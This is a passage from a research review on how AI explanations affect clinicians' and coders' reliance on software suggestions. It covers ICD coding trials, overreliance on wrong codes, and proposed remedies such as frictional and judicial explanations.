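Broader research on reliance is also inconclusive. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found the same trade-off as the CORA study. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered relative self-reliance by 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), by contrast, people overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% of the time with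 them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Trials of coding software

Of the tools tested in trials, ICD coding software is the most similar to the classifiers in question, but these trials have mainly measured speed and accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, a randomised trial of the Easy-ICD tool in Norway and Sweden, had the same focus.

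*Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* reports a 13-week randomised trial in which a language model made ten certified coders significantly faster without reducing their accuracy. In an earlier and smaller study, *Automatic ICD-10 Coding and Training System*, eight coders' median F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.922 with the software, but they took about as long as without it. Six improved and two got slightly worse. The coders seem to have worked without the software first, so practice may have contributed to the gain.

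These results show that coding software can help, but comparing coding with and without it can't isolate the effect of an explanation. Overall accuracy can also hide errors that the software introduced. For example, accuracy would still improve if a coder added five correct codes that the classifier found and accepted two wrong ones because their highlights looked right.

The experiment that Chanda and colleagues propose would suit coding well. Researchers could show coders a mixture of right and wrong codes, each randomly assigned no highlight, the passage an expert considers the best evidence, or a passage that only mentions the disease. They would count how many wrong codes the coders accepted in each condition. MDACE could supply right codes with evidence, but the researchers would have to choose the highlights for wrong codes themselves.

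Such a trial should also run long enough to detect learning. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a system that rates parts of a patient's visit as red, yellow or green. Over time, clinicians who used it began to avoid common mistakes before the system warned them. Coders might likewise learn from good highlights, or get used to accepting bad ones.

### Remedies with results

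Having physicians make their own diagnosis before they see the AI's may make them defer to it less, but it isn't enough. Columbia DBMI reports that Xu's team found both lay participants and physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's suggestion first, and that the effect on physicians was particularly strong with written explanations. But the physicians who used CORA always answered first, and they still gave up 15 of 23 right answers when they saw support for a wrong one.

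In a study of 28 clinicians that Ud Din and colleagues rate as having a low risk of bias, increasingly detailed explanations of breast cancer predictions were harder to understand and lowered diagnostic accuracy, but did not change trust. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* found that people who saw separate advice for each type of data, instead of one combined recommendation, were less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

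Training users may not be enough. Chanda and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a language model's flawed suggestions made physicians less accurate even though they had been trained in AI.

A more drastic remedy is to stop showing reasons. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that developers should discourage asking language models for reasons to show users. They think text in the form of step-by-step reasoning makes a model seem to understand its subject and therefore seem worth deferring to. Xu's results partly support them, since lay participants lost less accuracy from wrong predictions when these came without a written explanation. But they also gained less from right predictions, so removing explanations would help them only if the AI was wrong often enough.

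The most promising designs make it harder to accept a prediction without thinking. Only two of the six imaging studies that measured safety directly found a benefit, and both were designed to reduce overreliance. They tested "frictional" AI, which deliberately slows the user down, and "judicial" explanations, which present contrasting arguments as in a court case. Accuracy in one of the studies rose modestly, from 78.8% to 80.9%.

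A judicial explanation would be easy to adapt to ICD coding. In the earlier example of suspected pneumonia, the software would show "started on antibiotics for pneumonia" beside the sentence two pages later in which the doctors exclude the disease. A coder who saw both would be much less likely to accept the code. But the software would have to find the second sentence, and the classifier may have assigned the code because it missed that sentence.
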